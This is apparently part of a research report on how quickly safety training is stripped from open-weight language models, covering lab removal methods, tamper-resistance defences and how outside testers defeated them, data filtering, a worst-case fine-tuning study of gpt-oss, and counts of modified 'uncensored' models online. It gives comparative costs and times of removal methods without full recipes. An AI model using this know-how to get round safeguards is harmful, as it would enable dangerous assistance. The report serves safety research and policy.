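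| Days | Model, 43-day half-life | Qualys, year to October 2024 | Qualys, year to October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 89% | 60% | 68% |
| 28 | 64% | 27% | 35% |
| 91 | 23% | 15% | 21% |
| 182 | 5% | 9% | 13% |
| 364 | 0.3% | 5% | 9% |

The model predicts too little patching in the first month and far too much by the end of the year. Part of the early gap arises because the model counts from the day the patch appears, while Qualys counts from the day CISA lists the flaw. By the end of the listing day, owners had already closed 14% of the latest year's records.

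No other single half-life would fit the whole curve either. In the latest data, the share still unpatched falls with a half-life of about 22 days in the first four weeks, about 82 days between day 28 and day 91, and more than 300 days in the second half of the year. The pace can fall like this without owners losing interest. If some machines get every update quickly and others hardly ever do, the quick ones leave the unpatched group first, and the average pace falls because mostly slow ones remain.

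The model can still be used to compare how much speed helps attackers and owners. If attackers start on day 1 instead of day 5, they find 98% of machines unpatched instead of 92%. Over the whole life of the flaw, those four days add only about 7% to the time machines spend exposed to attack. If owners patch twice as fast, with a half-life of 21.5 days, and attacks still start on day 5, that exposed time falls by 54%, and the share of machines unpatched on day 28 drops from 64% to 41%.

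So exploits that arrive a few days sooner increase the number of vulnerable machines only modestly, because most owners would not have patched in those few days anyway. They matter most to organisations that patch within days, which used to be fast enough to keep them safe. The calculation also assumes that attacks are spread evenly over time. If attackers can hit every reachable machine on the first day, a patch brought forward to day 10 still comes too late for many of them.

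Lbath and colleagues suggest that the time it takes to install fixes may now be the critical delay, since AI models have built exploits from public patches within hours. The Verizon and Qualys data on installation end in autumn 2025, so they do not reflect that change or the surge in newly disclosed flaws in 2026. If owners' capacity to install fixes is as limited as Qualys believes, the share of flaws still unpatched after a month may since have grown.

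### What patching depends on

Patching is slow, but it eventually works for most machines. It first requires someone able and willing to write the fix. Sridharkumar and colleagues found that a lack of active maintenance was among the most common causes of long delays. When a project has no maintainer, there is no one to act on a reported flaw, and every user stays exposed unless they repair or replace the software themselves.

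A fix also needs an update channel, a way for the vendor to tell owners about the fix and deliver it. A browser that checks for updates has one built in. The channel is much weaker for a network device that an administrator must take offline to update, or for a program whose developer fixed a flaw without telling anyone.

Finally, the fix has to replace the flawed copy. An installed patch normally overwrites the faulty code, so attackers can no longer use the old version. But in a study of 4,080 security fixes cited by Lbath and colleagues, about 7% failed to remove the flaw fully. Developers also reuse code, so a user who had updated one program could still be running the same flaw in another. Sridharkumar and colleagues cite a study by Nappa and colleagues of flaws in shared code, which found that patches for different programs came out a median of 11 days apart and up to 118 days apart.

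All of this assumes that the owner wants the fix. Software owners usually do, because the person who decides whether to install a patch is often the one an attack would hurt. Owners put off updates because they are busy or afraid of breaking something, and rarely because they want to keep the flaw.

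## Laboratory tests of how long safeguards withstand removal

People who run an open-weight model may want its safeguards removed, whereas software owners usually want flaws fixed. Refusal training therefore has to withstand the person running the model, and laboratory tests measure how much computing, money and skill that person needs to remove it. Since 2024, removing ordinary refusal training has taken minutes to hours. Most defences meant to last longer have failed when researchers attacked them harder than their designers had.

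### How removal became cheap

In 2023, Qi and colleagues showed that further training, sometimes even on data that seemed harmless, could make a safety-trained model comply with dangerous requests (described in Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, 2025). Researchers then studied how much it costs to remove safeguards.

Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, removed the safeguards from Meta's Llama 2-Chat models for less than $200, using one GPU, the type of processor that trains and runs most AI models. The largest model, with 70 billion parameters, then refused about 1% of the harmful requests in two test sets and kept its general abilities.

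The price soon fell much further. In *Badllama 3*, Volkov (2024) removed the safeguards from the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 in 5 minutes for less than $0.50, and from the 70-billion-parameter version in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. Newer methods cut those times to 1 minute for the smaller model and 30 minutes for the larger. Volkov estimated that removal took hundreds of GPU-hours in 2022 and tens in 2023. The changes fit in a file of less than 100 megabytes that others can add to their own copies of the model.

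Also in 2024, Arditi and colleagues found a reason removal can be so quick. In 13 chat models, refusal depended largely on a single pattern of internal activity, and suppressing that pattern stopped the refusals while leaving most other behaviour intact. Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, notes that edits based on this finding need no further training. Later researchers disagree about whether a single pattern fully explains refusal.

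All these figures are computing times. They exclude the time spent developing a method and preparing data, and they do not start at the model's release. Volkov reports that a good modified version of the larger Llama 3 took 20 days to appear publicly, although the computing took less than an hour.

### Removal times in 2025 and 2026

In May 2026, the Financial Times removed the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than 10 minutes, using freely available software and no specialist hardware. The newspaper and the AI safety group Alice also asked modified models dangerous questions, and the models responded to questions about biological weapons, malware and child exploitation, according to The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*. The Financial Times did not report what share of harmful requests its modified Llama still refused, so the test is better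 evidence of how easy removal has become than of how complete it is. Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago told the reporters that removal once took "a more informed and persistent actor" and is now much easier for the average person.

The software's developer told the Financial Times that he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. Unlike the laboratory figures, this one is measured from the release of the weights. It also relies on the developer's account of his own product.

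| Test | Model | Reported time or cost |
|---|---|---|
| Lermen and colleagues, 2023 | Llama 2-Chat, up to 70 billion parameters | Under $200, one GPU |
| Volkov, 2024 | Llama 3, 8 billion | 1 to 5 minutes; under $0.50 for the slower method |
| Volkov, 2024 | Llama 3, 70 billion | 30 to 45 minutes; under $2.50 for the slower method |
| Financial Times, 2026 | Llama 3.3 | Under 10 minutes, no specialist hardware |
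| Young, 2026 | Eight models, 22 to 32 billion | Median of 18 or 81 minutes by type of edit, one GPU |

Young's times are longer than some of the earlier ones, but they do not show that removal has slowed, because they include an automatic search through 100 versions of each edit. Volkov timed only a single run of a method that already worked.

Safeguard removal works on models of very different sizes. Dombrowski and colleagues studied Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with between 0.5 billion and 405 billion parameters. A summary, *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* (2025), reports that the original Llama models tended to refuse dangerous questions about biology, while the modified ones answered at high rates. One of the two removal methods was further training on only 51 examples.

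### Whether newer models are harder to modify

The developer of one removal method reports that older kinds of edit increasingly fail on the latest models. If that were true in general, newer safety training would be giving model developers some extra time before safeguards are removed. Young tested the idea on five pairs of models, each with an older and a newer release. The models in four pairs had 22 to 32 billion parameters, and the fifth was a smaller pair from the Qwen family.

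Young applied two kinds of edit. Direction-based edits, like those of Arditi and colleagues, suppress patterns of internal activity linked to refusal. An optimisation-based edit adjusts the weights towards a stated goal without first looking for such a pattern. For each model and method, the software tried 100 versions. Among those that changed the model's harmless answers only slightly, it kept the one that refused the fewest practice prompts. Young then gave the selected models 972 other harmful prompts, and an automatic judge counted the refusals.

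The table shows how much the share of prompts refused changed from the older model to the newer one, in percentage points. A positive number means the newer model refused more. The last column gives the lowest share of prompts that each model refused under any method.

| Pair | Before any edit | After direction-based edits (average) | After the optimisation-based edit | Lowest share left, older and newer |
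|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | +13.1 | +10.7 | +34.4 | 3.9%, 14.0% |
| Gemma | +1.0 | +4.7 | −26.0 | 26.6%, 0.6% |
| OLMo | +0.8 | +36.9 | −2.5 | 3.6%, 10.8% |
| Mistral Small | +17.9 | −1.2 | −0.7 | 3.7%, 4.0% |
| Small Qwen | +16.4 | +17.3 | +14.2 | 4.7%, 18.0% |

Whether the newer model in a pair resisted removal better than its predecessor depended on the pair and the editing method. The difference in refusals kept after editing (newer model minus older) ranged from −1 to +37 points for direction-based edits and from −26 to +34 points for the optimisation-based edit. The newer OLMo model kept far more refusals than its predecessor after direction-based edits, but slightly fewer after the optimisation-based edit. In each of the four larger pairs, at least one method left the newer model with no more refusals than the older one.

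In both Qwen pairs, the newer model's refusal rate was already 13 to 16 points higher than the older one's before any edits. Subtracting that difference removes almost all of the increase seen after direction-based edits. In the Gemma pair, the increase came entirely from 200 requests for malicious code that Young had compiled. On the other 772 prompts, from public test sets, the newer Gemma kept fewer refusals than the older one.

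Many of the differences could also be due to chance. Young repeated the search only for the small Qwen pair, where a second run changed the share of refusals by a median of 9.4 points and by as much as 25.2. The 14.2-point increase after the optimisation-based edit fell to zero in the second run. If the larger models vary as much from run to run, the OLMo increase after direction-based edits is the only change that clearly exceeds chance under both of Young's estimates of this variation. A study by Labunets of a smaller OLMo model suggests that training on more varied refusals can make such edits less effective, but Young did not test whether this explains the result.

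Someone who wants to remove a safeguard needs only one method that works, so the last column is the most relevant to time to removal. In that column, the newer model kept more refusals in four of the five pairs, although the difference for Mistral Small was tiny. Other people's results weaken this sign of modest progress. Public modified versions of the newer Qwen and OLMo models refused just 1.4% and 0.7% of the same prompts, and their average ability stayed within a point of the originals, although they changed the model's ordinary answers more than Young's versions did. The table therefore shows the share of refusals left after a fixed search of 100 attempts under a strict limit, and a more persistent person could get it lower.

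Refusal counts also depend on the automatic judge. No person checked its verdicts on the modified models, and a simpler method, searching for typical refusal phrases, differed from it by an average of 7 points per model. A second automatic judge's verdicts closely matched the first's, but two such judges can make the same mistakes. The main judge comes from the same developer as the OLMo models and shares some training data with them. With the second judge, the OLMo increase was 32 points instead of 37.

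A direction-based edit failed completely on Gemma 4, which refused 89% of the prompts before the edit and 90% after it. The optimisation-based edit reduced refusals to less than 1%. A developer who had tested only the direction-based edit could have wrongly concluded that Gemma 4's safeguards resisted removal.

### Training that is meant to resist removal

Some researchers have also tried to make safeguards harder to remove by simulating attacks during training and adjusting the model until its safeguards survive them. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) presents a method of this kind as the first to withstand rigorous attack, though the method's designers chose and ran the attacks themselves.

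Qi and new co-authors then re-examined that method and another called RepNoise. According to *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026), repeating the attack with a different random starting point, or with other small changes such as different training data, overturned the original conclusions. Casper and colleagues put the best resistance found by outside testers at several hundred steps of further training, each step being one update of the weights.

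Designers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training examples. These figures are closer to several hundred steps than they appear, because one step usually uses several examples. At eight examples per step, 10,000 examples make 1,250 steps.

Zloczower and colleagues studied what happens when an attacker keeps training the model. An attacker can decide how long to train after the developer has settled on a defence and released the weights. The researchers surveyed 15 defences and found that each guards against a limited attack, such as a small change to the weights or a short simulated training run. They then tested six of these defences on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using three attack settings, for a total of 72 runs. Each run trained for 3,375 steps, going through 9,000 harmful examples three times.

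An automatic judge scored the models' answers to harmful prompts from 0 (useless) to 1 (fully useful). In all 72 runs, the final score was higher than the score at release, by 0.37 on average and by at least 0.02. On Llama 3.1, under the most aggressive setting, the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527 and the undefended one at 0.528. In most runs, harmfulness rose during the first pass through the examples, as it did in the undefended models, so the defences did little to delay it.

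One defence, VAA, did hold on one model, keeping the score of the open chat model Zephyr below 0.07 throughout. But it had already lowered the model's general ability score to 0.43, compared with 0.66 for the undefended version. A developer would have to publish a noticeably worse model to get that protection.

Other defences aim to make the model useless if somebody trains it on harmful material. One of them, CTRAP, only slightly damaged Zephyr, whose ability fell by 0.07 while its harmfulness rose from 0.03 to 0.52. VAA caused a larger loss, although it mainly aims to keep a model from learning harmful behaviour. When the researchers attacked Qwen3 with VAA in place, its general ability fell from 0.46 to 0.26, close to the score expected from guessing on four-option questions, so an attacker would gain little from the model.

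None of the 72 runs was repeated, and each used only one set of harmful examples, so individual scores are uncertain. The attacks were also limited to 3,375 steps, so they don't show whether Zephyr's defence would survive a longer one. *TamperBench* (2026) supports the general result. It tested 21 open-weight models, some with added defences, against nine kinds of tampering, and current defences of this type largely failed there too.

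### Defences against one kind of edit

Defences built specifically against direction-based edits work well against those edits. Young cites training by Yu and colleagues that cut the success rate of such an edit on Llama 3 8B from 53% to 10%. Muhamed and colleagues planted decoy patterns in a similar model to mislead software looking for the real one, which cut the success rate from 89% to 18%. Abu Shairah and colleagues trained models to give longer refusals, which spreads refusal over more of the answer. Under attack, these models' refusals fell by at most 10%, compared with 70 to 80% in ordinary models.

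An attacker can use a different edit from the one the developer prepared for. Kuo and colleagues, also cited by Young, applied a direction-based edit to models with defences against further training. It succeeded 79 to 98% of the time, compared with 99% on models with no defence. Defences against direction-based edits may likewise fail against other methods. Young recommends testing them against optimisation-based removal, which does not rely on finding a refusal pattern. If another method already works on the model, a defence against one method delays an attacker only for as long as it takes to switch. In Young's tests, the slower family of edits took a median of 81 minutes.

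Russinovich has proposed a defence meant to protect a model's hazardous knowledge even if its refusals are lost. The modified model answers hazardous questions, but most of its answers are deliberately false. An attacker would have to work out which answers are true, which would be hard for a novice.

### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

A developer can also try to prevent a model from learning dangerous subjects. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on the full data and others on data filtered to remove documents related to biological weapons. Their strictest filter discarded 8 to 9% of the documents. Running a more selective filter took less than 1% of the computing needed to train a model. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated subjects.

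The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge, using 305 million tokens (short pieces of text) of scientific writing on the filtered topics. The attack took about 10,000 steps and roughly 17 hours on two GPUs. The models were still substantially resistant at the end, lasting more than ten times as long as the best defences added after training. Further training on unrelated text, which quickly undid those defences, had no effect on the filtered models.

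This defence has the best record against further training, but the attack was small. It used 34 GPU-hours, which would cost about $140 at a rental price of $4 an hour. At the same pace, 500 steps would take about 50 minutes. Casper and colleagues warn that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, depending on the equipment and the model. They say it is unclear whether having to collect suitable training data would delay attackers for longer.

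Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using a fact it never learned if someone supplies it. When O'Brien and colleagues included a scientific abstract containing the answer in the prompt, the filtered models answered well. Adding circuit-breaking, which disrupts how a model processes dangerous material, prevented this. But no tested combination of defences withstood an attack in which the model was both trained further and given the information.

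How much this matters depends on how easily people can find the information. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can look up the right passage could also read it without a model's help. But human experts find and interpret such material better than novices do, and Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of whether large models trained on the material have the same advantage over filtered ones. If they do, a filtered model would remain a weaker assistant even with web access.

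How thoroughly the data is filtered also matters. OpenAI cut several biology datasets by about half when it trained gpt-oss, its 2025 open-weight model. It found that gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose training data was not reduced this way. The remaining half was apparently enough to learn from. Casper and colleagues judge that filtering works best for whole scientific fields and poorly for tendencies such as toxicity or a readiness to comply. They consider filtering an open question for subjects such as hacking, where attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

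### Willing models and able ones

Unlike filtering, refusal training doesn't limit a model's abilities, so removing refusals changes compliance much more than skill. In a study by David and Gervais that Young cites, one edit raised a model's rate of unsafe compliance from 0.10 to 0.47, while its score on a security task rose only from 0.46 to 0.50. Carleo and colleagues found that modified coding models agreed to insert vulnerabilities into programs, but that the models' size limited how often they succeeded.

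Young's results were similar. Across 42 modified models, average scores on five tests of ability changed by between −4.2 and +0.9 points. A model that stops refusing does not always give a harmful answer. For the four larger pairs, a separate automatic classifier classified 75% of the answers without a refusal as harmful.

Dombrowski and colleagues combine the two properties in one measure. They multiply the share of dangerous requests that a model complies with by its accuracy on multiple-choice questions about related subjects:

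effective dangerous capability = compliance × accuracy.

The safety gap is the difference in this product of accuracy and compliance before and after removal. Suppose a large model answers 80% of the questions correctly and a small one 40%, and removal raises the compliance of both from 5% to 90%. The product rises from 4% to 72% for the large model and from 2% to 36% for the small one. The large model's gap is twice as wide, although removal didn't improve the accuracy of either model. The gap also widened with model size in the real tests, because larger models answered more questions correctly.

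The measure is only a rough guide to danger. It assumes that a model that picks the right option could also give useful instructions, and multiple-choice scores can overstate knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the same biology questions. Under the formula, a model that followed this rule but knew no biology would appear to have considerable dangerous capability once it stopped refusing.

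### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Someone with enough money could remove a model's refusals and also train it in dangerous skills. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, tested this on gpt-oss before OpenAI released it. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good data and a computing budget of at least $1 million, and used OpenAI's own training methods.

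The researchers first trained the model to comply with unsafe requests. Its refusals fell to nearly 0%, and it kept its general abilities. They then trained it further in biology, giving it a web browser and specialist data, some of which a novice would have struggled to assemble. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 hacking challenges.

The biology scores rose substantially, partly because the model stopped refusing and partly because it became more skilled. On one set of long-form questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the modified one outscored the experts. Both versions did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, even though Wallace and colleagues had created training data specifically for that task.

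Training for cybersecurity achieved much less. The model had not refused any of the hacking tasks before the training, so there were no refusals to remove. Its score on professional-level challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error. Without hints, it completed no attacks on simulated networks. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor use of time and tools, which extra training in hacking did little to correct. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker can make that many attempts when searching published code for flaws, but so many against a live system would be conspicuous.

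In most of the tests, the modified gpt-oss scored below o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI classes a model as "High" risk in biology if it could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers concluded that gpt-oss did not reach the "High" level in biology or cybersecurity even after this training. Other open-weight models already scored at or near the level of the unmodified gpt-oss on most of the biology tests. Wallace and colleagues did not give those models the same extra training, so the comparison probably overstates what gpt-oss added.

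Other features of the study could make it understate the danger. The training data covered only part of the relevant skills, the model worked with fairly simple tools, and the researchers did not restore the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out. OpenAI was also assessing its own product. Still, OpenAI tested the model an attacker could make from the weights it released. As of March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test before release.

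The result applies to a model from August 2025. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open-weight models could reach the "High" level if progress continued. In cybersecurity, open-weight models are already much more capable than gpt-oss, as GLM-5.3's attacks on the Firefox browser show.

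## Counts of modified models in public repositories

Removing a model's refusals may take only minutes of computing, but someone must first decide that the model is worth modifying, and other people can use the result only after that person publishes it. The fastest reported removal came 90 minutes after a model's release, while a good modified copy of another popular model took 20 days to appear. At least one less popular model seems to have had no public modified copy after almost 20 months. Nobody has published the distribution of these times across many releases, so the evidence consists of a few dated cases and several counts of modified models.

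### Dated cases

The 90-minute figure for Gemma 4 is a claim by the developer whose software removed the safeguards. It covers only the removal, so other people may have waited longer for a copy.

Alibaba released Qwen3.8-27B, which has about 28 billion parameters, at 15:00 UTC on Friday 14 August 2026. According to EnGenious' *Qwen 3.8 Launched Friday. By Monday, It Had No Guardrails Left* (2026), someone uploaded a modified copy on Saturday, and a version for home computers followed on Sunday. If those dates are also in UTC, the first copy appeared 9 to 33 hours after the release. EnGenious sells audits of AI systems, so it has a reason to stress how quickly safeguards fail, and its figures for how well the copy worked come from the uploader. Young's tests of a public modified version support part of this account, but they date from November, so they do not show that an equally good copy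 existed on the first weekend.

The first modified copies of very large models are harder to date. Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3 on 28 August 2026, and running the model takes at least 217 GB (Cornelißen, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). Stokel-Walker (2026), writing for the news site Transformer, reports that a hosting site took down one modified version in early October, so a public copy existed within about six weeks of the release. Anthropic's researchers had already removed the model's restrictions for a test reported in September, at most 33 days after the release. Both figures are upper limits, and the first modified copy could have appeared within hours.

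Uploaders also target larger models. The Chinese company Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026 (Willison, 2026). The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, and its weights take up 1.56 terabytes. Stokel-Walker found that by November an uploader was advertising an unrestricted version of K3's successor, K3.1.

OpenAI released its gpt-oss models on 5 August 2025. VentureBeat reports that Jack Morris, a doctoral student at Cornell Tech, later published a less restricted version of the smaller one. Morris wanted to undo the model's training in step-by-step reasoning and return it to an earlier state. That change also removed some restrictions, so the case is a poor guide to how soon somebody removed the refusals alone.

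| Model | Weights released | First reported modified copy | Source of the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 2026 | Within 90 minutes (removal, not publication) | Developer of the removal software, in The Irish Times |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 14 August 2026 | 15 August 2026 | EnGenious |
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | 2024 | 20 days after release (first good copy) | Volkov |
| GLM-5.3 | 28 August 2026 | By the end of September 2026 | Stokel-Walker, on Anthropic's test |
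| OLMo-2-32B | March 2025 | None found by November 2026 | Young |

A list like this favours popular models, because a model that nobody modifies goes unreported. OLMo-2-32B is in the table only because Young searched for modified copies of all ten models in the study and found them for every model except this one. Young's own edits removed nearly all of the model's refusals, so the absence of copies is more likely due to lack of interest than to resistance to modification. Young has since published five modified versions, which may be the first available to download.

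In the language of survival curves, OLMo-2-32B was a right-censored case, and leaving such cases out makes removal look faster than it is.

Better records would help measure how quickly safeguards are removed. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a paper on the effects of holding weights back, recommends tracking when each model is announced, when hosted access first opens, when its weights are published, and when a given group of users can actually run it. Its list omits the date of the first working modified copy.

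### How 10a Labs counted modified models

The most detailed count is 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026). The security firm searched the main site where developers share models, using 55 search terms that included Chinese and Japanese words. It also went through everything that 15 prolific uploaders had published there. The search produced 17,727 candidate repositories, which are pages that each hold a model or a dataset. GPT-5, an OpenAI model, then sorted them:

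| Group | Repositories |
|---|---|
| Original modified models | 3,471 |
| Repackaged copies of modified models | 8,164 |
| Merges of a modified model with other models | 547 |
| Datasets classed as malicious | 178 |
| False matches | 5,367 |

An original is a model whose safety behaviour someone deliberately changed. A repackaged copy is an existing modified model in a compressed format, which stores each weight less precisely so the model can run on ordinary computers. The repositories date from January 2024 to early March 2026.

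No person checked GPT-5's labels, and 10a Labs did not measure how often the labels were wrong. Small errors could matter to the count of originals because there are many more copies than originals. If 5% of the repositories labelled as copies were really originals, the number of originals would rise by 12%.

The count also covers repositories rather than distinct sets of weights, so two people who modify the same model in the same way add two originals. 10a Labs did not test whether each model complied with harmful requests, so some models in the total may not work. But the search missed private copies and other hosting sites, including China's ModelScope.

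Models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, which many home computers can run, make up 41% of all entries. Among entries whose base model 10a Labs could identify, Meta's Llama accounts for 52% of those based on Western models, and Alibaba's Qwen accounts for 80% of those based on Chinese models. The Chinese share of new entries grew from 1% in early 2024 to 55% in the second quarter of 2025, and has since stayed between 43% and 51%. 10a Labs attributes this growth to the wide availability of Qwen rather than to any preference for Chinese models.

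Data from 10a Labs could supply the missing distribution of removal times. 10a Labs has the publication date of every repository and the origin of the base model for about 94% of them. A researcher could calculate the time from each base model's release to its first modified copy, treating models without a modified copy as right-censored. This would still measure the time to the first public copy that remained online until the search, but it would cover far more than five models.

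### What automation changed

Until late 2025, removing refusals from a model generally required some knowledge of how language models work internally. New software then let people do it with a single typed command. 10a Labs found no models made with this software in October 2025 and 132 in November, when they accounted for 55.5% of all new originals. Total output averaged about 89 originals a month in the 22 months before the software came out and about 338 a month in the four and a half months afterwards. Roughly 44% of all the originals counted date from those last four and a half months.

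The new software probably does not explain the entire rise. It accounted for 54% of new originals in early 2026. If its share was about the same throughout the final period, people made about 183 models a month with it and another 155 by other means. Those 155 alone are well above the old monthly total of 89. Growing interest or a better supply of models to modify could explain the rest. The software's true share may also be higher, because 21% of all originals show no sign of how they were made, and 10a Labs knows only the general type of edit for another 17%.

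Deletions could also make the growth look larger than it was. If 10a Labs searched the site only near the end of the period, its count would leave out models uploaded in 2024 and deleted in 2025 but include almost everything uploaded in February 2026.

Automation brought in more people, increasing the number of accounts that had published an original modified model from about 640 to at least 1,055. Users of the new software were also more likely to publish more than one model. Only 48.7% of them published just one, compared with 69 to 75% of those who used further training. One account modified models from 72 different families in 79 days.

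That last case suggests that automation might shorten time to removal, even though the computing was already quick, because someone who can work through nearly one model family a day has little reason to skip the obscure ones. The monthly totals do not show whether this has happened, since 338 originals could be many versions of a few popular models or single versions of many models.

### How copies spread

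Other people repackage each original an average of 2.4 times, but the number varies widely. Others made about 1,800 copies of one uploader's 192 originals, or more than nine each. Without that uploader, the average falls to 1.9.

Modifying and repackaging models are mostly the work of different people. 10a Labs counted at least 1,011 accounts that repackage modified models, and only 24% of the accounts that modify models also repackage. Modification is spread across many accounts. Of these, 61% have published only one modified model, and the 22 most active have produced 31% of the total. Repackaging is much more concentrated, with three accounts making 52% of the copies (36%, 11% and 4%).

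The account with 4% of all copies describes itself as part of the same team as the one with 36%, so a single team may be behind 40%. The account with 36% takes requests from the public, in about 3,000 discussions so far, and has automated part of the conversion. The account with 4% has made more than 26,000 conversions, mostly of other models. 10a Labs saw no sign that either account coordinates with the people who make the originals.

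Deleting an original model does not remove its copies, because they sit under separate accounts. Copies also spread to other sites. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) found that 33% of the models they identified on the main site had spread to five other platforms.

10a Labs argues that app developers can use a modified model at scale only after somebody has repackaged it. Its evidence is a count of public software projects that use such models. New projects rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. The increase sped up in mid-2025, several months before safeguard removal became automatic. At that time, a service that lets people install repackaged models with one command was maturing. The timing fits 10a Labs' argument but doesn't prove it, since the models were also improving in 2025. If the argument is right, the date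 of the first repackaged copy matters more to most users than the date of the first modified one. In EnGenious' account of Qwen3.8-27B, the two dates were only a day apart.

### Why the totals differ

*Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) counted 8,608 repositories from 1,303 accounts. That is more than twice the 3,471 originals that 10a Labs counted, although Sokhansanj's data end six months earlier. Lin and colleagues counted 11,598. The totals differ mostly because the studies counted different things.

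| Count | Method | Latest data | What it includes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10a Labs, originals | Search terms and uploaders, sorted by GPT-5 | March 2026 | Models that somebody modified on purpose | 3,471 |
| 10a Labs, all groups | The same | March 2026 | Originals, copies, merges and datasets | 12,360 |
| Sokhansanj | Search terms and fixed rules | September 2025 | Originals and copies | 8,608 |
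| Lin and colleagues | Links between models and datasets | Published August 2025 | Any model without safeguards | 11,598 |
| Stokel-Walker | Tags | July 2026 | Models that carry certain tags | Over 6,500 |

Sokhansanj searched the names, tags and descriptions of models on the same site for words such as "uncensored", and counted each repository as one model. The total therefore includes repackaged copies, so the closest comparison is with 10a Labs' figure for originals and copies together. At 89 originals a month, with an average of 2.4 copies each, 10a Labs' collection would have held about 6,000 models by September 2025. Sokhansanj's higher figure also covers models from 2023, and the search terms included "roleplay", which people use for many models made for interactive fiction. Sokhansanj kept doubtful cases, while 10a Labs used GPT-5 to screen the candidates from its search and excluded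 30% of them.

Sokhansanj gave 50 unsafe requests to 20 such models. They complied with 80.0% of the requests on average, compared with 19.2% for five unmodified models. GPT-5 judged the answers and agreed with Sokhansanj on compliance in 99.7% of a sample of 300. The selection favoured large and recent models, but the result is good evidence that the labels are usually accurate. It also shows that some modified models still refuse a fair number of requests.

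Lin and colleagues mapped how 17,104 models and their training datasets were related, starting from 1,218 models they already knew to lack safeguards. If somebody had trained a model on a dataset of harmful answers, for instance, the researchers' software could flag that model as probably lacking safeguards too. This method finds models that a search of names and descriptions would miss. The researchers checked a random sample of 84 of the 11,598 models counted as lacking safeguards, and all 84 lacked them. That result is still consistent with an error rate of up to about 3.5%, or some 400 models.

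Lin and colleagues' definition matters more than those possible errors. They counted any model without proper safeguards, including models that never had any, such as Mistral-7B-v0.1, which the French company Mistral released without refusal training. Their count therefore cannot measure safeguard removal.

The developer of the automatic software told the Financial Times in May 2026 that people had used it to make more than 3,500 modified models. 10a Labs' data imply only about 800 by early March, excluding repackaged copies. The figures are compatible if his count includes those copies, which would more than triple the total, and models added in the following two months.

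None of these totals measures how quickly safeguards are removed, though Sokhansanj's monthly figures come closest. The number of new modified models per month rose after the release of Llama 2 in July 2023, and again after Mistral's first releases that autumn. Sokhansanj takes this as a sign that groups of people were ready to adapt each new model as it came out. Because the figures are monthly, they cannot distinguish a delay of one day from one of two weeks.

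The counts are also weak evidence of which safeguards are hard to remove. Models based on Microsoft's Phi family made up 3.5% of the modified models uploaded before March 2025 and 1.4% of those uploaded later. Sokhansanj suggests that Phi's safeguards may be harder to remove, but Phi may instead have become less popular. OLMo-2-32B had no public modified copies for a long time, yet Young removed its refusals easily.

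### What downloads show about use

People had downloaded the models in Sokhansanj's count 43.1 million times by September 2025, close to the 38.4 million downloads of a single ordinary model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The hosting site had no figures for 837 of the 8,608 repositories, so the true total is higher. The developer of the automatic software claims 13 million downloads in well under a year for models made with it.

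The hosting site counts downloads but does not publish how many people made them. Download counts can overstate the number of users, because someone who rents a new machine each week may download the same model each time, and repackagers download originals to convert them. The counts can also understate it when one download serves many people. 10a Labs describes a company that commissioned a modified model and sells access to it, so its customers do not need to download anything. Such hosting may have been unusual in 2025, since Sokhansanj found only one modified model among the 529 on a large service that offers models from many developers.

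People also download popular models for reasons unrelated to refusals. Mistral-7B-v0.1 had over 19 million downloads in Lin and colleagues' data, but developers commonly use models like it as a starting point for their own training. Adding its downloads to those of modified models would greatly overstate the demand for models without safeguards.

Downloads are even more concentrated than repackaging. In Sokhansanj's data, five accounts supplied 60.6% of downloads and 20 accounts supplied 85.8%. The paper's abstract attributes the 60% to the top 5% of accounts, or about 65 accounts, but this must be an error because the top 20 alone supplied far more than 60%.

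It is less clear whether people prefer compressed or uncompressed copies. An earlier version of Sokhansanj's paper reports that compressed models made up 47.5% of the repositories but only 10.1% of the downloads, which would weaken 10a Labs' argument that repackaging is important. Yet the most active account in Sokhansanj's data had 21.5% of all downloads, and 10a Labs lists the same account as the largest repackager. These figures are compatible only if many of that account's downloads were of uncompressed models, or if Sokhansanj mistakenly counted many compressed models as uncompressed. The second explanation is plausible because Sokhansanj inferred compression from labels and counted any model without a label as uncompressed.

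A download count does not show whether anyone ran a model or what they used it for. 10a Labs considers software projects built on modified models more informative, because project descriptions often state a purpose. It found 1,643 such projects and classed 25% as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous.

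## Reports of misuse after release

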